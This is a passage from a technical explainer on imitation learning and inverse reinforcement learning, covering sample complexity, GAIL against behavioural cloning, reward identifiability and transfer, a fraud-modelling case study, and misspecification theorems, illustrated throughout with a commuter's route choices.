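A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator doesn't meet the condition of always acting the same way. For random choices, Foster and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall whose main term is proportional to √(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n), so halving the shortfall can take four times as much data. σ² is the variance in Q caused by the demonstrator's own randomness, summed over all steps. At the junction it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.2², or about 0.44.

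They also trained clones on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and varied the length of the task. With rewards scaled to be comparable, the shortfall didn't grow with length. An older example by Ross and Bagnell, which researchers often cite for quadratic growth in the shortfall, is weak evidence against cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that cloning solves it perfectly after one demonstration.

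### What a map saves

Knowing the environment doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a fixed multiple of H/n. This holds even if the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and can ask the demonstrator what to do.

Knowing the transitions helps more when there are many states and the policy is unrestricted. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) reports that if the policy may also differ at each step, the error of behavioural cloning can be of the order of |S|H²/n, where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps and n is the number of demonstrations. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning,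 Optimally*, show that an algorithm that knows the transitions can reduce this to |S|H^(3/2)/n, which is about seven times smaller for 50 steps. They also prove that with three or more states, no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2)/n in general.

These results put no restriction on the reward and don't assume that the demonstrator is competent. Rajaraman and colleagues also consider a learner that can assume the demonstrator is optimal. This assumption doesn't reduce the data needed if the learner isn't given the transition probabilities. When it is given them, an algorithm achieves an error of order 1/n in three-state problems where all the reward comes at the end. So without a restriction on the reward or the policy, assuming rationality reduces the data needed only if the learner can work out what a rational person would do.

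### What a small reward class saves

A problem with only one step has no transitions to learn, so it isolates the effect of the reward class. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a program that learns to answer questions from examples of correct answers. A question may have a vast number of correct answers, and any of them is acceptable. They assume that the true reward, which separates correct answers from incorrect ones, is one of K known candidates, but they assume nothing about which correct answer the demonstrator prefers.

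Maximum likelihood, the principle behind cloning, can fail here however much data it has. Suppose every question has two possible answers, yes and no. Under a strict reward only "yes" is correct, and under a lenient reward both are. The strict reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers "yes", which fits both rewards. A policy that answers "yes" to every question in the record and "no" to all others is still correct under the lenient reward. No policy has a higher likelihood, so maximum likelihood may choose this one.

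Assuming that the demonstrator picks uniformly among the correct answers, as a Boltzmann-rational one with a very high β would, rules out such policies but can also fail. Suppose 11 answers to a question are correct under the true reward and 10 are correct under a false one. Only one answer is on both lists, and the demonstrator always gives it. Each demonstration has a probability of 1/10 under the false reward and 1/11 under the true one, so maximum likelihood picks the false reward. If the program then answers uniformly from the false list, it is right one time in ten. The error comes from assuming uniform choice, since repeating the demonstrator's answer would be right every time.

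Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives each candidate reward a weight, initially 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rewards that accept each possible answer and gives the answer with the highest total. It then receives the demonstrator's answer and drops every reward that rejects it. Among the remaining rewards, it doubles the weight of those that reject the algorithm's own answer, since it is never told whether that answer was correct.

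Doubling never adds more weight than dropping removes, so the total never exceeds K. The true reward's weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2ᴹ after M mistakes. Since 2ᴹ can't exceed K, M is at most log₂ K. With a million candidates, the program makes at most 19 mistakes, however many correct answers each question has. In the yes-or-no example, it answers "yes" from the start because "yes" is correct under both rewards.

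The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is always right. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, a more general version of the algorithm still works, but its error falls more slowly. The algorithm must also store a weight for every candidate reward, which is practical for a million candidates but not for every setting of a neural network's parameters.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse whole journeys, assuming a small reward class and known transitions. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning showed the error falling as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, as does the extra KL divergence compared with the best policy in the class. Their measure of squared error gives little importance to errors that barely affect behaviour.

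The rate is faster because the calculation uses only d averages from the demonstrations, such as minutes per trip. The error in an average falls as 1/√n, and near the best fit the extra divergence depends on the square of that error. The demonstrations needn't cover every state, but the record must exceed a minimum length and no combination of features may be redundant.

The 1/n rate holds even if no reward in the class explains the behaviour. The fit then approaches that of the best reward in the class, but more demonstrations don't remove the remaining misfit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when the class contains the true reward and transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the upper and lower bounds on the error needn't match, because chance events, such as an unlucky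 run of traffic jams, can distort the averages. Their results are purely theoretical. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning with d policy features is of the same order, d/n, so neither method generally needs fewer demonstrations.

### GAIL against behavioural cloning

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The demonstrators were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning. Each demonstration contributed about 50 state-action pairs. On the three simplest tasks, GAIL beat cloning at every size of dataset. The table converts their scores on the other six to a scale where random actions earn 0% and the demonstrator earns 100%:

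| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 101% |
| | 25 | 95% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% |
| | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 73% |
| | 25 | 24% | 102% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | 76% |
| | 25 | 77% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% |
| | 240 | 59% | 108% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | −61% |
| | 18 | 98% | 89% |

The exception is Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning came close to the expert while GAIL did worse than random actions. GAIL improved with a bonus for randomness but still did worse than cloning.

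Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. Cloning on Walker scored 89% with 11 demonstrations but only 24% with 25. More data shouldn't lower the score, and the averages for the larger tasks don't cover several training runs, so luck in training probably had a large effect.

GAIL needed few demonstrations mostly because it also trained on simulated data. Its classifier was a neural network with two layers of 100 units, so its reward class wasn't small. On Hopper it had 200 recorded state-action pairs from four demonstrations, but it also trained on 25 million simulated pairs. Ho and Ermon gave the same amount of simulated data to a method that matches feature totals and draws its rewards from a small linear class. That method equalled the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations, but on Ant it did worse than random actions at every dataset size. A small reward class reduces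 the number of demonstrations needed only if it contains a suitable reward.

A later study raises doubts about applying these results to people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices in GAIL and related methods, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tuned only on artificial demonstrations may perform badly on human data.

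### Predicting people from little data

The same trade-off appears when a robot has to predict a person. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car that had to merge in front of a human driver. One version of the robot inferred how much weight the driver's reward gave to features such as distance to other cars and forward progress. Another used a neural network trained to predict the driver's movements directly.

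When the simulated driver matched the reward model's assumptions exactly, that model needed the least data. The network failed to improve even with many more recordings, unless some came from a car already following the best plan. The reward model remained useful when the driver departed from its assumptions, but Swamy and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because some of its wrong predictions suited the robot's short planning horizon. They also caution that they tested only one task, and that real drivers may not depart from the assumptions in the ways they simulated.

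Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used recordings of real people playing Overcooked. They start from the premise that the Boltzmann model can't learn a person's habits once the reward is known. Suppose a man can walk to work by three routes, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1, and he takes the route with reward 4 four days in a row. At β = 1, the model still gives the route with reward 5 a probability of 72% on the fifth day.

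Their model applies the formula to policies instead of actions or journeys:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Each person follows one fixed policy, so every observed choice is evidence about the next. After the same four days, the model assigns a probability of 73% to the route worth 4.

There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn 1,000 random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for policies that were good and varied. They then sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the actions so far. None of this training used human data.

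In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a policy cloned from other people's games, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. GAIL did about as well as cloning or slightly worse.

Most of the recorded actions in this comparison were "stay", so a model could score well by predicting that people would do nothing. With those actions excluded, the Boltzmann model did better but still trailed both others, and the new model was slightly less accurate than cloning. A version that learned habits without being given the reward had looked competitive, but it did poorly once "stay" was excluded, so access to the reward explained much of the new model's success. The game supplied the reward here, and Laidlaw and Dragan left it to future work to infer an unknown reward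 with their model.

### When to restrict the reward and when to imitate

A restricted reward usually has some misfit that more data can't remove, whereas the error of a cloned policy keeps shrinking if its class is broad enough. For the driver, let b be the KL divergence between her behaviour and the best policy that any three-weight reward can produce. The total divergence is then roughly b + 3/(2n) for the reward and 300/(2n) for the cloned policy. The two are equal at

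n = 297/(2b)

With one journey a day and a misfit of 0.1, cloning takes about four years to overtake the restricted reward. With a misfit of 0.5, it takes about ten months, and with a misfit of 0.01, it takes about 40 years. These figures are rough, particularly if she rarely visits some of the states.

The observer doesn't know b, but can fit both models to part of the record and compare the log-probabilities they assign to the rest. Repeating the comparison with half as much data to fit shows how much each model improves with more data. If the reward model has levelled off while the cloned policy is still improving, more journeys will favour cloning.

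When demonstrations are scarce, a restricted reward is the better choice if the analyst trusts its features and has a map or simulator to plan with. If the analyst doubts the features but simulation takes little compute, GAIL is worth trying, although the evidence for it with human demonstrators is weaker. When demonstrations are plentiful and the program will act in the environment where people recorded them, behavioural cloning is simpler and doesn't depend on a theory of how people choose.

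## Reading the fitted reward and reusing it elsewhere

People who fit a reward instead of cloning behaviour usually want to predict what someone will do in a new environment, or to understand why that person acts as they do. Both uses require the reward itself to be right, not just the choices it predicts. Identifiability is the extent to which perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour would determine their reward.

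### What noisy choices determine

A reward of zero everywhere fits anything done by a driver who always chooses the best route. But it predicts that a Boltzmann-rational driver picks routes uniformly at random, so any preference for the motorway rules it out.

Her slips also show how she ranks the options she rarely takes. Suppose she takes the motorway on 90% of evenings, the back streets on 8% and a toll road on 2%. At β = 1, the back streets are worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more to her than the toll road. A self-driving car that isn't allowed on motorways should therefore take the back streets. If she had taken the motorway every evening, her record wouldn't help the car choose between the other two routes.

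Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy model with a known β, all rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy rank every possible policy in the demonstrator's environment the same way. These rewards, which have the form r(s,a,s′) and so can depend on the next state, differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

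Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Suppose one route home crosses a bridge. Give the bridge a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of zero. At γ = 0.9, driving onto the bridge earns an extra 9 and driving off it costs an extra 10. The cost comes one step later, so it counts for only 9 when she decides whether to cross, and it cancels the bonus. Every road off the bridge costs the same extra 10, so her choices there don't change either. The shaped reward describes a woman who loves reaching the bridge and hates leaving it, but it predicts the same choices as a reward that ignores the bridge.

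Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The slip road takes 2 minutes, so its reward is −2 whether the motorway is clear or jammed. A reward of −12 for a clear motorway and +28 for a jam has the same average, because 0.75 × (−12) + 0.25 × 28 = −2. Her choices would be the same under this reward, although it describes someone who is very pleased to find a jam. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

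In the town with 100 states and four actions, a reward that depends on the state, action and next state consists of 40,000 numbers. The driver's policy determines only 300 combinations of these numbers. What it leaves undetermined does no harm when planning in the same town, but a cloned policy and a map are already enough for that. A fitted reward is therefore worth having only if we can learn something from it about other environments or about her motives.

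The extra information from noisy choices depends on the noise following the Boltzmann formula. The Alignment Newsletter remarks that one of the main papers on identifiability doesn't seem to argue that the maximum entropy model describes people better than a model of perfect choice does.

### When the environment or the discount changes

Suppose the city gets rid of the jams, so that the slip road always leads to a clear motorway. If the driver's reward for the slip road is −2 whether the motorway is clear or jammed, the motorway's Q rises from −15.5 to −11, above the −17.7 of the back streets. If the reward is −12 when the motorway is clear and +28 when it is jammed, the motorway's Q falls to −21. At β = 1, the model predicts that she takes the motorway on 99.9% of evenings under the first reward and 4% under the second, although both rewards fitted her old choices perfectly.

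Skalse and Abate illustrate the same problem with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose a reward function gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right. Trying to go right then gives an average reward of 1. If the ground stops being slippery, it gives −1, so an agent that used to go right under this reward function now goes left.

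Any change to the transition probabilities, however small, removes the guarantee that the fitted reward has the same best policies as the true one (their Theorem 52). The difference in how two rewards rank policies can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest possible difference. Whatever the observed behaviour, the rewards that fit it can differ by 1 in the new environment (Theorem 53).

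A tiny change can do so much damage because redistribution can involve rewards of any size. Suppose the reward for the slip road is −102 when the motorway is clear and +298 when it is jammed, which again averages −2. If the chance of a jam falls from 25% to 24%, the average drops to −6, and the back streets become the better route by 1.6. If the reward is instead −2 in both cases, the motorway is still better by 2.4.

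Small changes are less of a risk to an analyst who can rule out such extreme rewards. If every outcome of the slip road has a reward between −30 and 30, redistribution can lower the road's average reward by at most 0.43 when the chance of a jam falls to 24%, which is too little to change which route is better. The theorems describe the worst case. A sensible reward, such as −1 per minute, may still work in a new environment, but observing the old behaviour isn't enough to prove that it will.

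Skalse and Abate note that their theorems about changed transitions no longer apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because such a reward can't be redistributed between next states. They caution that this restriction may not restore the guarantee, and it generally doesn't if the reward is otherwise unrestricted. Cao and colleagues' formula shows that such rewards can still differ by v(s) − γΣP(s′|s,a)v(s′), which contains the old transition probabilities. For example, adding 300 to the reward of every action in the jam and subtracting 0.9 × 0.25 × 300 = 67.5 from the reward of the slip road leaves her choices the same if nothing else leads to the jam. When the chance of a jam falls to 24%, the two changes no longer cancel, and the back streets again become the better route.

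Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Theorems 54 and 55 show that any change to it removes the guarantee if her actions affect where she goes. Suppose potential shaping adds 900 for driving onto the bridge and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9, the 1,000 is discounted to 900 and the two cancel. At γ = 0.91, it is discounted to 910, so a planning program would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the bridge. Anyone who reuses a published reward should therefore keep the discount factor it was fitted with.

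Restricting the reward class can also remove this freedom. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are nonzero on only one transition, which can't differ from each other by potential shaping. They also describe a probabilistic version of their analysis. If a person's true reward is probably simple and the fitting procedure looks for simple rewards, a guarantee that holds for all simple rewards will probably hold for that person. The analyst still has to decide what counts as simple and check that the guarantee holds for that class.

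### Observing people in several environments

The most direct remedy is to observe the same person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if a single reward on states and actions explains the person's policies in two sufficiently different environments, those policies determine it up to a constant. Observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough, if the observer knows both factors.

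They express "sufficiently different" as a condition on a set of linear equations:

w(s) − γΣP(s′|s,a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ΣP̃(s′|s,a)w̃(s′)

Symbols with a tilde belong to the other environment, and the equation must hold for every state and action. Each side is a change to the reward that would not affect behaviour in one of the environments. If the equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant, then adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both.

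Even if the condition holds, two similar environments may be of little use in practice. Cao and colleagues note that the estimate is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the reward. Suppose an observer wants to know how much worse a jam is for the driver than a clear motorway, and the true difference in value is 20. The observer records 100 evenings with a 25% chance of a jam and 100 more after the chance has changed, with β = 1 and nothing else different. If the new chance is 24%, the standard error of the estimate is about 54, which is too large to be useful. If the new chance is 40%, the standard error is about 3.

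The leftover constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. It can matter if a program's actions determine when the episode ends, because adding 2 to the reward of every step makes longer journeys more attractive. The analyst then needs to set the constant another way, for instance by making the reward for being at home zero.

Choosing environments carefully is worthwhile when demonstrations are hard to collect. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. This suits settings that researchers can control, such as a robotics laboratory where they can change the friction of an object, or a driving simulator where they can change the road conditions. Researchers who study commuters usually have to wait for the environment to change, for example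 through roadworks.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that β is known. It first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate the weights. It then calculates how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment is to each combination of weights, and picks the environment that would reveal most about the combinations that are still uncertain.

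Villin and colleagues prove that after the initial cycle, the worst loss in any of the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments doesn't affect this rate. In other environments, there may be an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones.

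They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, or from just one of them, and then acted in 1,000 new environments. In one version, the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree. In the other, some were much alike and others were unusual. The table gives the largest loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100:

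| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from actively chosen environments, no initial cycle | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward from actively chosen environments, with initial cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward from all ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
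| GAIL from one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Using several environments made the biggest difference when they were evenly varied, while choosing among them helped mainly when they were not. The reward fitted in a single environment did worse than a cloned policy in both versions of the experiment, probably because the planning program acts on parts of the reward that the data did not determine. This result undercuts the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a copy of the behaviour. GAIL's poor results are unsurprising, since its reward becomes flat once the learner matches the demonstrator.

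In another test, the demonstrator moved through mazes towards one of three goals. Without the initial cycle, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the results of taking the mazes in turn with 100. It often picked mazes that were impossible to solve. In an open maze with every goal walled off, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that every square it could reach had the same reward.

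These demonstrators were all simulated agents that followed the maximum causal entropy model exactly, in environments small enough to solve without approximation. Villin and colleagues also extend their guarantee to demonstrators who depart from the model, with an extra error proportional to the value they lose by doing so.

### When there is only one environment

Sometimes a single environment is enough to identify the reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout. They distinguish weak identifiability, where the behaviour determines each trajectory's total reward up to a constant, from strong identifiability, where it determines the reward of each state and action up to a constant.

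If every action has only one possible outcome and there is a single starting state, the maximum entropy model is always weakly identifiable. A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can recover that total, up to a constant, by taking logarithms. Identifiability can fail when outcomes are random. If every action sends the agent to a random state with the same probabilities, its choices don't affect where it goes, so it chooses at random even when one state is worth much more than the others.

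A fixed ending can expose potential shaping. At γ = 0.9, the shaped reward adds 9 when the driver reaches the bridge and subtracts 10 when she leaves. If the task ends while she is on the bridge, she keeps the 9 without losing the 10. The shaped reward then predicts that she will try to finish on the bridge, which an observer can check.

Moving from weak to strong identifiability requires enough variety in the possible trajectories. Suppose there is no discounting, the driver's position alternates between junctions and streets, and every trip contains equally many of each. Adding 1 to the reward at junctions and subtracting 1 on streets then leaves every trip's total unchanged. As the Alignment Newsletter explains, Kim and colleagues prove that a condition called coverage rules out this kind of ambiguity. There must be a step T at which the agent could be in any state, and the task must last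 at least 2T steps. If the driver can get from anywhere to anywhere else, one place where she can wait for a step is enough, because waiting lets her arrive at any state at the right time.

Coverage is easy to check from a map, but the other assumptions are harder to meet because real journeys have random delays and few people plan as if everything stops after a fixed number of steps.

Another option is to use assumptions about the reward to choose among those that fit. Shehab and colleagues, whose methods look for the reward with the fewest changes over time or the fewest features, tested how well the choice with the fewest features transfers. They simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid that valued two places, home and water, by amounts that varied over time. They fitted rewards on an open grid, then used them to predict behaviour on a grid with added walls and on one with sticky squares, where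 the agent usually gets stuck. The scores are log-likelihoods, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Source of the predicted behaviour | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with the fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy model with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
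| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The reward with the fewest features came close to the true one. The copied policy beat both other fitted rewards on the grid with walls and one of them on the sticky grid. This fits the pattern in Villin and colleagues' results.

The conditions favoured the method, because the true reward consisted of two features and the researchers supplied the demonstrator's exact policy. Estimating that policy can take a huge amount of data. In a separate test of the method that looks for the fewest reward changes, the true reward changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found about one change with 200,000 trajectories and needed eight million to find all five correctly.

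### Whether people can read a fitted reward

The other reason to fit a reward is to understand it. This can be straightforward when the reward has a few named features. If the driver's reward is −1 per minute and −2 per pound of toll, saving a minute is worth 50p to her. This ratio doesn't depend on β, and the observer can test it by checking what she does when a toll changes. Missing features can distort the weights, as we saw earlier, but it is still clear what each weight is meant to measure.

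A neural network's parameters have no such meaning, so an analyst has to study its outputs, perhaps by colouring each place on a map according to its reward. Potential shaping makes such maps hard to trust, because two networks trained on the same journeys could make identical predictions even if one assigns a large bonus and a large penalty at the bridge and the other assigns neither.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined learned rewards with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They found that the rewards often relied on incidental aspects of the environment, so a reward may fail when those aspects change. They also found that the methods often drew attention to irrelevant changes in the output. Potential shaping can produce such changes, since a large jump in reward does not affect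 behaviour if a later step cancels it.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, suggest simplifying the reward before reading it. Their method searches for a simpler equivalent reward, such as one with more zero values, and visualises it. For the driver, it could remove the bonus and the penalty at the bridge. They report that the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. Simplifying by potential shaping is also safe for planning, because it leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. However, the simplest reward may not be the person's real one. A driver who enjoys reaching the bridge and dislikes leaving it would get the same simplified map as a driver who doesn't notice the bridge.

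An interpretation of a fitted reward is a hypothesis, so it needs a test that it could fail. The analyst can refit the model with a different random seed and check whether the interpretation still holds after simplification. A stronger test is to predict what the person will do when the environment changes. It also helps to run the whole procedure on a simulated person whose reward is known.

### An example from payment fraud

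*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses an interpretable reward to model fraud at Ant International, a digital payments company. The system, PaySeqGen, treats a fraudster's payments as a series of choices about the card, device, amount and waiting time. Its reward is a weighted sum of named features, some of which combine an action with what happened before it, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after the company rejects a payment. PaySeqGen also generates artificial fraud for training the company's detectors.

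To interpret a real series of payments, He and colleagues compare each payment's reward with the average reward of the alternatives the system considers at that point. They look for runs of payments that score above this average, then identify which features contribute most. In their main example, the fraudster quickly retried the same amount on several cards, then continued with a lower amount. The largest contributions came from features such as retrying the same amount, switching cards and waiting only briefly after a failure.

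They turned this into a rule and tested it on other payment histories. The rule matches 6 to 12 consecutive payments that form two stages. Within each stage, the amount stays the same and the card changes at least twice. The amounts in the later stage are at least 20% lower, and every payment before the last fails. The rule matched 35 of 885 histories that ended in fraud (4.0%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.2%). Requiring a drop of 10% or 30% instead gave similar results.

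The rule describes a real pattern that is about 16 times as common in fraud, although it covers only a small share of cases. He and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. It doesn't show how much the reward contributed to the rule, because the drop in amount was found in the payment records, not in the weights. A useful comparison would be a rule written by an analyst who had seen only the records.

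The test also doesn't show that the weights describe what fraudsters want. They presumably switch cards to get a payment through, not because they like switching. A positive weight on switching therefore describes a tactic that works under the company's current rules. If the company began to block devices instead of cards, fraudsters would probably change tactics, but a reward with a positive weight on switching would still predict that they switch cards.

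The evidence that the artificial fraud is useful is stronger. In offline tests, the company's main detector caught a larger share of fraud among the riskiest 2% of cases when the artificial fraud was added to the training data. The share rose by 1.6 percentage points, whereas adding fraud generated by a cloned policy lowered it by 0.4 points. In a 30-day trial on live payments, the system helped catch 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented losses of $9,738. These results support PaySeqGen as a way to imitate fraudsters, but it could do that well even if its weights did not reflect their motives.

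## Checking whether systematic mistakes are being read as preferences

A positive weight in a fitted reward can come from something the person wants, a tactic that works, or a mistake the person keeps making. An analyst can't tell which from the weight alone, because any of them can make the same action more frequent. The analyst therefore needs to know which mistakes distort the fitted reward, how badly, and how to look for them.

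### Which departures from the model do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set two standards for an inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the person's true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. In a longer analysis, they work out exactly which departures from the Boltzmann model still allow the inferred reward to meet each standard.

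The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard if and only if the person's most frequent action in every state is also the best one (Theorem 56), because the most frequent action always gets the highest fitted Q-value. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on only 60% of evenings, although her true gap of 2.2 implies 90% at β = 1. The inferred gap shrinks to 0.41, but the motorway still has the higher fitted Q-value.

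Someone who only wants a program to take the best action can therefore tolerate a wrong curve. A mistake does harm once it becomes the most frequent action, as the commuter's did. With many options, the most frequent action may be chosen well under half the time. If the driver has five routes, a route she wrongly takes on 30% of evenings may be her most common choice.

The theorem assumes that the fitted reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. A small reward class can expose mistakes, but it may be unable to reproduce the behaviour, and the fitted reward can then favour the wrong option even where the person usually chooses the right one. Suppose another driver values scenery at 1.0 and a toll at −0.9, so a scenic toll road is worth 0.1 more to her than a plain road. She takes a free scenic road over a plain one 51% of the time, avoids a toll on a plain road 99% of the time, and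 takes the scenic toll road over a plain one 51% of the time. Her most frequent choice is the best one in all three cases. Fitting one weight for scenery and one for tolls at β = 1, with equal numbers of observations from each case, gives 0.78 and −1.47. A program that maximises this reward never takes the scenic toll road over a plain one.

The guarantee doesn't hold for the maximum causal entropy model, because a demonstrator who follows it may prefer a worse action that leaves more options open. Suppose the ring road is worth −12 and the town centre leads to four streets worth −11 each. A driver whose noise applies to the optimal Q-values heads for the town centre 73% of the time at β = 1. An analyst who fits the maximum causal entropy model attributes ln 4, or 1.39, of the town centre's appeal to having four streets. The fitted reward then makes each street 0.39 worse than the ring road,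 so a program that takes the best route under that reward chooses the ring road and loses 1 every evening.

The stronger standard is much harder to meet, because the Boltzmann model recovers the full ranking of policies only if it has no error other than in β (Theorem 57). The error in β may vary with the reward, so people who care more can also choose more carefully, but each person's β must be the same in every state. A driver who is careless only at a confusing roundabout meets the weaker standard and fails the stronger one. The inferred reward still leads to the right exit, but it understates how much the exit matters to her compared with choices elsewhere.

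Ranking the lesser options wrongly does harm only when the best option is unavailable. Suppose the driver's three routes are worth 0, −1 and −2, and she takes them on 70%, 10% and 20% of evenings. She takes the worst route more often than the second-best because it has the clearest signs, so the fitted reward puts it higher by ln 2, or 0.69. If roadworks close the best route, maximising the fitted reward would mean taking the worst one. A model of perfect choice does worse, since Skalse and Abate prove that no misspecification is harmless for it (Theorem 58).

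### Small errors in the discount, the map or the policy

An analyst can also be wrong about what the person believes. Suppose the driver thinks that the motorway jams one evening in ten, when the true figure is one in four. She then values the motorway at −12.8 instead of −15.5, and takes it on 99% of evenings. An analyst who has accurate traffic statistics, and knows every value except the extra cost of a jam, infers that this cost is 8. The true cost is 20, but a 25% chance of losing 8 has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of losing 20, so both explain her choices.

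The inferred reward is still higher for the motorway, but it leads to the wrong choice when the city opens a bypass that avoids the jams and lowers her reward by 3 in other ways. The risk of a jam lowers her true reward by 4.5, so she would be better off on the bypass. A program using the inferred reward counts that risk as only 1.8 and stays on the motorway.

For the common models, any error in the transition model or discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee of finding the best policies (Theorems 62 and 63). To measure the resulting error in the reward, Skalse and Abate remove potential shaping and redistribution from each reward by taking its smallest equivalent version. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and halve the distance between them. This is the 0-to-1 scale from the previous section, on which exact opposites are 1 apart. Theorems 73 and 74 rule out any guarantee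 that this error is below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards.

The proof relies on pairs of people who behave identically but have different rewards, such as the drivers with the constant and the extreme slip-road rewards from the previous section. An analyst who believes the chance of a jam is 24% instead of 25% has to infer the same reward for both drivers, although the two rewards favour different routes on that map. In some such pairs, the rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

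As with the transfer theorems, these pairs can involve bizarre rewards. Theorem 73 may not apply if rewards depend only on states and actions. Within a sensible class of rewards, the error from a wrong discount depends mostly on how far ahead the consequences are. Suppose a driver discounts at 0.88 per step, the analyst assumes 0.9, and an immediate toll fixes the scale of the reward. The inferred penalty for a delay two steps ahead is 96% of the true penalty. For a delay 50 steps ahead it is 32%, because the discrepancy compounds with each step.

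By Theorem 72, no continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that a small change in policy, whatever its cause, leads to only a small change in the inferred reward. Suppose one driver prefers the motorway by 0.01 and another prefers the back streets by 0.01. At β = 1, the first takes the motorway on 50.25% of evenings and the second on 49.75%. Their rewards are opposites, so the distance between them is 1, yet it would take about 40,000 evenings to tell the drivers apart.

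Skalse and Abate point out that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. The distance also ignores how much is at stake, so reversing a preference worth 0.01 counts as the worst possible error. Requiring every reward to have a minimum size doesn't remove the problem (Theorem 84), because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. For instance, we could add a big bonus and a matching penalty to both drivers' rewards in the bridge example from the previous section.

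A similar problem arises with people who choose very reliably. Suppose two drivers both prefer the motorway. One considers the back streets 10 worse and the toll road 20 worse, while the other considers the back streets 20 worse and the toll road 10 worse. At β = 1, each leaves the motorway about once in 22,000 evenings. Their records will look the same for decades, although their rewards are 0.5 apart on the same scale. Small errors in the policy are safest to ignore when a person's preferences are neither very weak nor very strong compared with the noise.

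### A bound on the damage

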